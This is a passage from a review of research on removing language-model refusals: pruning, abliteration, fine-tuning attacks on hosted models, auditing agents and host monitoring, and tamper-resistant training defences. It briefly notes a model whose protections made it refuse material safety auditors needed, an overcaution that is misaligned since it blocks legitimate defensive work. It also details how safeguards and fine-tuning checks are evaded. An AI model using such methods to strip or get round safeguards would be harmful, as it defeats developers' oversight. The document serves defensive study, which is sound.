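In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to requests that were dangerous, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

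This greater complexity changes little for misuse, because the refusals that survived were not the ones that stop a criminal, and finding more than one direction has not made safety refusals harder to erase. The newer results are more useful for understanding where refusal training falls short. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of model safety across languages, summarises an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found one direction for a request being harmful and a separate one for refusing it, so a model can still register a request as harmful while answering it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that the internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful reply gets longer, although the signal shows clearly only at the special markers that open the assistant's turn. The models in these experiments could still detect harm, but detecting it no longer led them to refuse.

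### Sparse safety weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked how much of a model is needed only for refusing. For each weight in the 7 and 13 billion weight chat versions of Llama 2, they estimated how much it mattered for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for ordinary tasks. They then removed weights that were important for refusing but not for ordinary tasks.

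Removing fewer than 3% of the weights brought the attack success rate close to 100%. Removing about 2.5% of the ranks had a similar effect. Ranks are the independent components that make up a weight matrix, and they are the unit in which low-rank adaptation works.

The claim that ordinary ability survived needs care, because the researchers accepted any average accuracy above 50% on six standard tests. The 7-billion-weight model scored 58% before any removal. Guessing would score about 37%, since half of the tests offer two possible answers and half offer four. A fall to 50% would therefore erase more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The results for ranks are more convincing, because one of the altered models complied with 71% of harmful requests in ordinary use and still scored 58%.

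The weights that matter for refusing overlap with those needed for ordinary tasks, so they do not form a separate safety module. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusing, including those that ordinary tasks also needed, accuracy fell to about 35%, which is no better than guessing. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, and it uses many of the same weights for both.

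Sparsity looks like a natural explanation for cheap fine-tuning, since an attacker would need to disturb only a small part of the model. The group tested this by holding the safety-critical weights fixed while they fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. If fine-tuning worked by damaging those weights, the refusals should have survived. With 100 training examples, the attack success rate was 94% when all the weights could change and 89% when two thirds of them were fixed. Only in the smallest run, with ten examples, did fixing the weights help much, lowering the rate from 53% to 23%. (These figures come from a search for stock refusal phrases.)

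Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Sparsity can explain why a direct edit works so well, but it explains fine-tuning poorly. A developer could not solve the problem by locking a small set of weights, even if users were unable to unlock them.

### Whether deeper refusal training holds

If refusals fail because they are only a few tokens deep, deeper ones should be harder to remove. Of the three accounts, only the one based on first words predicts this. Qi and colleagues tested the prediction by further training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Many of the training replies began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then turned into a refusal, which trained the model to recover from a bad start. Its general quality declined slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

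| Test | Attack success rate, original model | Attack success rate, deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on an obedient persona | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning with a secret phrase, phrase present | 90.9% | 80.0% |
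| Fine-tuning on summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

The prediction held well when nobody was trying to retrain the model to comply with harmful requests. Supplying the start of a harmful answer almost stopped working, and harmless fine-tuning did much less damage. Deliberate fine-tuning still succeeded more than half the time. The researchers did not have Meta's training data, so they deepened the safety training of an already trained model, and training for depth from the beginning might do better. But the attacks in the table ran for a fixed length chosen in advance, and a real attacker could continue for longer.

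Newer training methods reach further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method suppresses harmful text about three times as strongly as a standard method across the whole reply, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. The paper gives this as the reason the model better resists an attacker who writes the opening of its reply. That attack doesn't change the weights, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would resist fine-tuning.

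### A defect of present methods or a limit

Part of the weakness is a defect that developers can correct. Refusals are shallow because the training data never shows a model recovering from a bad start, and a few hundred examples of recovery made a clear difference. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could benefit a great deal from this correction.

There are also reasons to think the problem goes beyond shallow training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists "elasticity" among the current explanations. In this account, further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretrained state because pretraining uses so much more data than safety training. The image experiments fit this idea. Kim and colleagues found that unsafe pictures returned early in fine-tuning, before the model had learned the Pokémon style. In one set-up the share of unsafe pictures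 rose from 3.9% to 20.0%, though in another it fell slightly.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) makes the strongest claim. It argues that fine-tuning on an unrelated task first moves the weights in directions that do not affect safety, but that this separation is unstable and later steps drift into directions that do. The paper offers a proof that the loss of safety is "structurally inevitable" near the original model, given three conditions on the model's geometry and the task. This is a serious reason to doubt defences that only steer fine-tuning away from the safety-sensitive directions. The proof does not rule out every possible method, because it does not apply to a model that violates one of the conditions.

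A person who holds the weights chooses the data, the training objective and the length of the training. The developer used a modest amount of training to turn a base model that answered harmful requests into one that refused them, and there is no general reason why reversing that change should take much more. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to reverse it at all. Wei and colleagues point out that Meta had already published the base versions of Llama 2, which had no refusals to remove.

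The drop from 88.9% to 55.2% suggests that developers can make refusals harder to remove than they are now. But as long as the knowledge remains in the weights, an attacker only has to change whether the model uses it, which takes far less data than teaching the subject. To force an attacker to teach the model the subject, a developer would have to keep the knowledge out of the model or remove it, and then show that a short round of training does not bring it back.

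## Experiments on models that stay on the developer's servers

GPT-3.5 Turbo lost most of its refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2023, even though its weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. Researchers have since tested stronger hosted models, and hosting companies now run checks at several points between the customer's data and the model's answers.

### GPT-4's fine-tuning service in 2023

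Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, would resist the removal of its safety training better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) OpenAI did not yet offer GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. The group worked with the company as a red team, attacking the safeguards with its agreement. The researchers could only upload pairs of requests and answers and choose the number of training passes through them.

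They uploaded 340 pairs, then tested the model on 59 other requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service. The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to four of these (6.8%) and the fine-tuned version to 56 (94.9%). The original's harmful answers were mild, and included an article promoting gambling and an email advertising payday loans. The 94.9% figure includes answers that helped with a request while advising against it, so it is a looser measure than the harmfulness rate Qi and colleagues used for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

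GPT-4's general ability hardly changed. Its score on the MMLU exam fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and the largest drop on the five tests was three percentage points. The researchers estimated the total cost at under $245, including about $63 for fine-tuning. Most of the rest would pay people to write the harmful requests.

The researchers removed a hosted model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on answers from a weaker open-weight model that had been modified to stop refusing. The fine-tuned model was more capable than the one that supplied the answers. A host therefore cannot assume that an attacker needs expertise to produce harmful training data.

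After Zhan and colleagues reported their findings, OpenAI added filters. When the group tried again, the service rejected some harmful requests, but their training examples still passed. Researchers have continued to evade OpenAI's screening of training data on later models.

### Tests on later models

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also change a hosted model in ways that a count of refusals would miss. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports tests on GPT-4o mini, which still refused harmful requests more often than the open-weight models in the comparison. However, its answers to the requests it did not refuse could become more toxic. After training on Dolly, the collection of everyday instructions, it produced a threat to kill the user for voting in an election, behavior the original model did not show.

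Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) report the most detailed test of a defence in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make eight malicious versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, following attacks from earlier research. All eight got past OpenAI's existing checks, and they confirmed that each attack worked. For comparison, they made five versions with no harmful purpose, including one trained on protein data and one on text in Kashmiri.

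One proposed defence was an auditing agent, a language model that investigates each fine-tuning job before the customer can use the result. The agent can read the training data, question the model before and after training, and run a safety benchmark. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the host sets the threshold for blocking a job. A lower threshold catches more attackers but blocks more honest customers, so the detection rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless jobs that the agent flags.

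| What the auditing agent could use | Attacks detected at 0% false positives | At 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, both models and the standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, both models and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
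| The above, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

A standard benchmark alone did poorly at detecting malicious models because many of them looked fairly safe when asked ordinary test questions. The agent did better when it could form a suspicion from the data and then test it. It identified each of the eight attacks with at least some combinations of tools, though not in every audit.

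The headline detection rate of 56.2% is uncertain because each combination of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false positive rate amounts to a single audit. When the best-equipped agent couldn't run code, it detected only 4.2% of attacks at that rate, but at a 5% false positive rate its result was almost the same as with code. A few high scores for harmless models can therefore determine whether the agent appears to catch half of all attacks or hardly any. Some of these false alarms were partly right, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards.

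Even at a 1% false positive rate, the agent would flag about 100 honest customers among 10,000 jobs. If those jobs included ten attacks, it would catch five or six. Staff would have to look into each flagged case before banning anyone, though the agent may still be worthwhile as a second check.

Safeguards can also hinder defensive work. Egler and colleagues ran their agent on Claude Sonnet 4 because the stronger Claude Opus 4 had extra protections that made it refuse to engage with some of the dangerous material an auditor has to examine.

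### Which developers still offer fine-tuning

In January 2024, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to offer it. By late 2026, their approaches to fine-tuning had diverged.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. They can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires the model it is based on, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January. OpenAI does not present the closure as a safety measure.

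In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to training on example answers, listed only the GPT-4.1 family from April 2025, although customers could already use GPT-5.5. The models open to fine-tuning were therefore well behind OpenAI's best, which limited what an attacker could gain from a successful attack. OpenAI's minimum of ten training examples offered no comparable protection, since Qi and colleagues had needed only ten for their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

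According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026. In September, it began a preview of reinforcement learning for Gemini models through its web console. Customers write the scoring rule or have another model do the scoring, so the host has to examine the scoring as well as the data. Google offers fine-tuning for a recent model, but not for Gemini 4 Argon, which it describes as its frontier model.

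Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers fine-tuning through Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers. In mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed several of Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, as models that customers could fine-tune. A company can therefore host its strongest models without letting customers fine-tune them, and offer fine-tuning only on models where a failure would matter less.

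### The layers a host can add

A company that hosts a model can screen fine-tuning data before training begins. As of March 2025, Microsoft did this automatically and stopped the job if it found harmful content above a set level of severity. It told the customer which kinds of harm it had found and did not charge for the failed job. This feedback helps honest customers correct mistakes, but it also gives dishonest ones some information about the filter.

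The host can also test the new model after training, before releasing it to the customer. Microsoft did this too. OpenAI tests tuned models in 13 categories and blocks a model if too many of its answers in any category fail. Many of the categories cover offensive or distressing content, such as hate, harassment and sexual material, while one covers instructions for illegal acts. This balance matters because the moderation tools in the 2023 experiments detected toxic language much more reliably than useful help with a crime.

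Once a model is in use, a host can check each request and answer. A separate filter could in principle block a dangerous answer even from a model that had lost its refusals. Egler and colleagues did not include such monitoring in their experiment, so their detection rate covers only one layer of defense. A host that also monitored use might do better.

How much a second layer of defense helps depends on whether both layers fail in the same cases. The auditing agent missed about 44% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. If a request filter missed half of the remaining harmful use, and its errors were independent of the agent's, about 22% would get past both. Attackers will look for a method that defeats both, so the true figure could be much higher.

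OpenAI's *safety checks*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, describes how OpenAI combines filtering with account controls. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning, and if it continues past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also hold back an answer while it runs further checks.

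A company with thousands of users could lose access to OpenAI's models because of one of them. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that such companies attach a stable code to each user's requests so that OpenAI can block only that user. It also asks the companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI may currently block users for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

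An attacker who is caught can open a new account and try again. If the auditing agent caught each attempt with a probability of 56.2%, independently of the others, an attacker with three unconnected accounts would have an 82% chance of getting at least one tuned model through. The real odds would vary with the attack, since the agent catches some much more easily than others. The detection rate for single attempts therefore overstates the protection if the host cannot tell that several accounts belong to the same person. Identity checks help by making each new attempt harder.

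Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS will keep customers' inputs and outputs for certain models for up to 30 days so that automated systems can check them for abuse. Customers eligible for one of its programs are exempt until the end of 2026. AWS does not share the stored material with the models' developers, which protects customers' secrets but leaves the search for abuse to AWS instead of the developer, who knows the model best.

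Finally, a host can withdraw a model, which Meta cannot do with the released weights of Llama 2. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models due for retirement, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two hosted models whose refusals researchers removed in 2023. OpenAI routinely retires old models and normally gives at least six months' notice for widely available ones, but it can act faster for safety reasons.

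These controls fit Toh and Jain's proposal to match access to a model's capability and risk. Toh and Jain argue that a provider can detect an attack through its fine-tuning service and revoke the attacker's access, unlike with downloaded weights. The evidence supports the claim about revoking access better than the claim about detection. A host can cut off a customer, but all eight attacks in the 2025 experiment got past OpenAI's existing checks, and the experimental agent missed many of them.

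### One model under different safeguards

A host can also give different customers different safeguards on the same model. In September 2026, Google Cloud began a preview of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which covers Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Organisations that pass verification can use these models for defensive security work without the default restrictions on dual-use requests, which could serve either defence or attack. The restrictions still apply to other customers.

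Verifying customers is useful in security work because a tester checking a client's network may need the same information as an attacker planning to break into it, and the wording of the request may not reveal which of them is asking. With refusal training alone, the developer has to choose one answer for both. Verification lets the developer help the tester and still refuse an anonymous customer.

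Google Cloud lists the Claude models under their usual names, which suggests that both groups use the same trained model, though its announcement does not explain how Anthropic applies the restrictions. If the weights are the same, the difference in misuse robustness comes entirely from the terms of access. Measuring that difference would require an attack success rate for each group on the same requests.

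Google's own cyber models are less clear examples. Google offers Gemini 4 Argon to customers generally, but it offers the "Cyber Permissive" version, meant for defensive work, only to approved organisations. The permissive version may have been trained separately. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, also restricted to approved customers, had further training, so any difference between it and the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash could come from the weights as well as from the access rules.

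OpenAI has a similar arrangement for organisations with beneficial uses in the life sciences, which can apply for a less restricted version of its services. In all these cases the developer accepts a new risk. For example, a criminal who poses as a security firm, or takes over a real firm's account, gets the weaker safeguards. Robustness to misuse within the verified group then depends heavily on how carefully the company checks applicants and monitors them afterwards.

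### Fine-tuning services, copies elsewhere and weight theft

A fine-tuning service gives users more control than ordinary hosting but less than open weights, because the host still chooses the models and the training method. The method can affect whether fine-tuning changes a model's refusals. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that low-rank adaptation was not enough to change the refusals of certain open-weight models, so the researchers retrained all the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can make that switch, but a customer of a service can do so only if the host offers full retraining.

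Once a host discovers a successful attack, it can block the attacker or delete the altered model, but it cannot take back answers the attacker has already received. Someone who needs a single set of instructions might finish before the first warning, while a criminal who wants daily help with fraud has to avoid detection for as long as the fraud lasts.

The release mode that matters for misuse is the least restrictive one available, so hosting a model adds little protection if people can also download its weights. In October 2026 Google Cloud began offering DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a hosted service. Google can protect its own service by monitoring and banning customers, but anyone it turns away can download the weights.

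Weight theft would also take a model out of its host's control, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case. If the thief kept the files secret, one group would gain the model, probably one with the skill and hardware to run it. Publishing the files would have much the same consequences as an open release. Verification programs would then offer no protection, because applicants the developer had rejected could use the stolen copy.

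A model's weights can still be stolen after the model is retired. When OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1, customers will lose access to it, but any copy of the weights that the company keeps will still need protection. So will any copy held by a cloud company that runs a model for its developer, and a thief needs to steal only one copy.

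## Tests of training methods meant to survive tampering

When someone has their own copy of a model, any protection against misuse has to be in the weights, and a handful of fine-tuning updates undoes ordinary refusal training. Researchers have therefore looked for more tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning ones that survive deliberate changes to the weights. If one of these worked well enough, robustness to misuse would depend on training even for an open-weight model.

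An attacker needs a model that is both willing to help with something harmful and competent enough to be useful. Some defences try to stop fine-tuning from producing harmful answers. Others allow the attack but make the model incompetent in the process. Data filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

### Training against simulated attacks

In TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), the developer attacks its own model throughout training. The method starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to be robust. In each round, a simulated attacker copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, or weight updates. The algorithm measures how unsafe the copy has become, calculates which changes would make it safer, applies those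 changes to the original model and discards the copy. After 750 rounds, this kind of attack should make little progress on the original model.

In symbols, with θ again standing for the weights, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ × [average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR is high when the attacked model is unsafe. L_retain is high when the model predicts harmless text badly or when its activations on that text drift from their original values. The two λs balance safety against ordinary ability. Solving this exactly would also require tracking how each change to θ alters the course of the attack, which may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

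The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), Henderson and colleagues had used a similar scheme on an older type of language model that fills gaps in a text, training it to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa's group tried this objective on a chat model, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell, so the attack was only slightly delayed. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead rewards high entropy, meaning the attacked model spreads its guesses about the next token as evenly as it can. After enough training with this objective, the simulated attacker failed at every step of its attack.

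Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Guessing would score 25% on these questions. The team ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, most of them 500 steps long and many of a kind not used in TAR's training.

| WMDP subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks (average) | Best rival defence after attacks | Other subjects, no defence | Other subjects, TAR |
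|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The rival defences lost most of their effect, while the TAR models' scores stayed close to guessing. TAR held up less consistently against methods that train only a small add-on, and against some learning rates that differed from those used in its training. It also made the model less capable for ordinary users. Scores on other subjects fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, with the biosecurity version losing about 30% of its advantage over guessing.

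TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR, a small improvement on the 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation rating from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale.

Even the stronger results depend on which attacks the developers chose. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested TAR and RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. The original conclusions no longer held when they repeated the attacks with different random seeds, training software or data, so an attacker may not need a sophisticated method to break these defences.

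### Longer simulations

One possible fault in TAR is that its practice attacks are too short. Each round needs a fresh simulation, so a developer who wanted to rehearse attacks of many hundreds of steps could not afford the computing. A group based largely at Tsinghua University proposes a cheaper way in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Their method, PATCHER, runs one long simulated attack and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then reuses δ for a series of defensive updates, each of which reduces

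α × L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the model's loss on safe answers and α is a number between 0 and 1. The first term trains the model to stay safe after the attack, and the second keeps it safe as released.

The group tested PATCHER mainly on a model with 1.5 billion weights. After an attacker retrained all the weights on one harmful dataset, the PATCHER model fulfilled 18.2% of the requests in AdvBench, compared with 56.0% for an ordinary safety-trained model and 91.2% for a TAR model. TAR therefore did worse than ordinary safety training in this test, although the group was comparing its own method with a rival's and may not have found the best settings for TAR.

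The main claim for PATCHER is that it cuts attack success by 53% to 68% compared with the next best method, but all three figures behind this claim come from a single attack dataset. With a different attack dataset, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 71.4% for PATCHER and 76.1% for the ordinary model.

The paper's own mathematics also shows why longer rehearsals may not settle the matter. Let T_train be the number of steps in the simulated attack and T_test the number in the real one. The relative error in the signal that guides the defender's training is then at most about

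η × [M₁ × T_test + M₂ × G × (T_test − T_train)]

for a small learning rate η, where M₁, M₂ and G are constants that describe the shape of the two losses. Making the simulation as long as the real attack removes the second term. The first still grows with T_test, which the attacker chooses after the developer has finished training. The result also assumes that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation.

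### Making harmful fine-tuning backfire

Self-destructing defences accept that an attacker can fine-tune the model, but try to make the fine-tuned model useless. The best example is SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang's *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025). Henderson and colleagues' method is also called self-destructing, but it works more like TAR, since it tries to stop the model from learning the harmful task.

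SEAM uses the gradients that drive training. Let g_harm be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_ord the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker changes the weights by −η × g_harm, which lowers the harmful loss. To a first approximation, the same step changes the ordinary loss by

−η × (g_harm · g_ord)

A training step towards harmful answers lowers the ordinary loss when the two gradients point in similar directions (a positive product) and raises it when they point in opposite directions (a negative product). SEAM therefore trains the model to have opposing gradients, so that every step towards harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. It does this by minimising the cosine similarity of g_harm and g_ord, which runs from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones. Two further terms raise the loss on harmful answers and train the model to refuse.

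The trap works only against attacks that follow the gradient, and abliteration does not. Kuo and colleagues tried abliteration on versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had trained with SEAM and TAR. They used requests from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts.

| Model | Attack success, no attack | Attack success, abliteration | MMLU score, no attack | MMLU score, abliteration |
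|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special defence | 13% | 85% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% | 48.4% |

The SEAM model answered most of the harmful requests and lost only 1.5 points on the MMLU exam, so it did not destroy itself. The attack figures favor the attacker because the researchers tried 96 variants of abliteration and counted a request as fulfilled if any variant worked. With one variant chosen in advance, the success rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

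TAR looks strong in this table, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 20 points before any attack. On HarmBench, another collection, the TAR model fulfilled 29% of the requests with no attack, and the undefended model fulfilled 7%. In a second experiment with different settings, abliteration succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests with TAR, 98% with SEAM and 99% with no defence. Fine-tuning succeeded on 50.4%, 73.4% and 76.6% respectively. TAR offered some protection in each case, though the amount varied widely, and SEAM offered almost none on this measure. Kuo's group trained SEAM on the data TAR uses, so the SEAM developers' own version might do better.

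A developer can also simulate abliteration during training. Kuo and colleagues combined this with TAR, which lowered the attack success rates to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for abliteration. This is better than TAR alone, but the model still fulfilled a large share of harmful requests after either attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tests should also cover manipulation of prompts and activations, since people who run a model themselves can do this without changing its weights.

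### How long the protection lasts

An attacker whose first attempt fails can keep training. To measure the effect of longer training, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied each of six defences published since 2024 to four open-weight models and attacked every combination at three learning rates. The six did not include TAR or SEAM. Each attack made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps, and the researchers checked the model at 21 points during each attack.

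In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end of fine-tuning than at release. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1 by how useful the answers were for the harmful request, rose by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness was already rising during the first pass through the data.

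Results varied by model and defence. The defence VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on Zephyr-7B, but the defended model scored only 42.5% on tests of general ability before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so an attacker would have gained little from the model. Attacking Llama-2-7B-chat with the defence Vaccine raised both harmfulness, from 0.013 to 0.393, and general ability, from 45.1% to 53.7%.

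Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with a single dataset, so the figures for individual runs are rough. The agreement across 72 runs is more convincing. They attribute this agreement to a feature shared by the 15 defences they reviewed. Each defence protects the model only against a limited kind of attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack, and anyone else who trains the model can go beyond those limits.

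Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reach a similar view from a wider review. Developers of defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in tests by other researchers, the best resistance the review found was several hundred training steps. Part of this gap comes from the units, since one step usually covers several examples. At eight examples per step, as in the experiment above, 5,000 examples make 625 steps. Several hundred steps is still an improvement on ordinary safety fine-tuning and unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge), which attackers undo within dozens of steps. The defences that last longer tend to seriously damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

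Results from different papers are hard to compare because each group picks its own attacks. TamperBench (Hossain and colleagues) and the Safety Gap Toolkit (Dombrowski and colleagues) address this by running a standard suite of attacks on any model. Casper and colleagues consider such toolkits useful but incomplete. No suite yet covers the full range of ways to alter a model, and results can still depend on each attack's settings. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that, in testing on this larger scale, fine-tuning attacks do the most damage and existing defences weaken as the attacks vary.

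### Keeping knowledge out of the model

All of these methods start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, and much of it can remain after training. In the TAR experiment, an unlearning method called RMU cut the model's biosecurity score from 70.5% to 31.2%. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 64.9%, so RMU had mostly made the knowledge harder to reach.

Data filtering acts earlier, by removing documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining begins. Carefully checking trillions of tokens would take a lot of computing, but a multi-stage filter can run a quick check first and carefully check only the documents it flags. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) used such a filter to remove material related to biological threats. The filter used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

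The filtered models had much less knowledge of these subjects and resisted thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, roughly ten times what independent testers have found for defences added after pretraining. The comparison needs some care because the lower figure comes from researchers trying to break other people's defences, while the higher one comes from the group that built the filter. O'Brien is also the second author of the review by Casper and colleagues, which is favourable to filtering.

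According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found that one version of filtering also failed on the company's open-weight gpt-oss models. The reason is hard to establish because developers seldom say how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering. A filter that misses a small share of the relevant documents might leave enough for a large model to learn from. Larger models learn more from each document, so they may need stricter filtering, though this is unclear. A developer may discover the problem only at the end of a long training run and might then have to start again. Filtering also does nothing for models that are already public.

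### Where filtering works and where it fails

The research that Casper and colleagues reviewed suggests that filtering can produce a durable safeguard when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes a very narrow scientific topic, examples of toxic language, or examples of people complying with harmful requests.

The likely explanation is how much an attacker has to restore. Fine-tuning on a few examples can change whether a model answers, so filtering out harmful replies gains little. Virology consists of many separate facts and methods, so an attacker has to find a large body of correct text and train on it for a long time to restore them. A narrow topic falls in between, since a model that knows the surrounding science may work out what is missing or learn it from a short text.

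The TAR results fit this pattern, although TAR does not filter anything. With TAR, a model's biosecurity scores after an attack were about half what they would otherwise have been, but on the same model TAR lowered the success rate of attacks on refusals by less than nine points. The two experiments used different objectives and attacks, so they are not a controlled comparison.

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data offers little protection if somebody supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a text that contained the answer, such as a scientific paper. Current models can also search the web and combine what they find. A model trained without the subject might search the technical literature less well, as a novice usually does compared with an expert, but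 Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Some unlearning methods stopped the model from using information in its prompt. Those methods did not survive tampering, so a developer can't yet protect against both tampering and supplied information by combining them with filtering.

Filtering is also harder where harmful and legitimate work require the same skills, as in network security. Removing everything about how attackers exploit flaws would produce a poor security assistant, while removing only openly criminal texts would leave most of the skill in place. Filtering is best suited to subjects that few users need, unlike cybersecurity, and it is still unclear whether it can limit abilities of this kind.

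### Wrong answers after tampering

Developers could also train a model on false information about a dangerous procedure, instead of leaving it with none. Casper and colleagues describe early work on this kind of editing, which has side effects and is less reliable when questions are phrased in unexpected ways. *Fool's Gold* proposes a conditional version, in which the model behaves normally until somebody removes its refusals, then gives fluent answers that contain a critical mistake.

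Russinovich, who also led Microsoft's experiment with a single training request, simulates abliteration during training. He trains the altered model to answer hazardous requests with plausible text that has one essential element wrong. Separate loss terms keep the unaltered model close to its original behavior, including its refusals.

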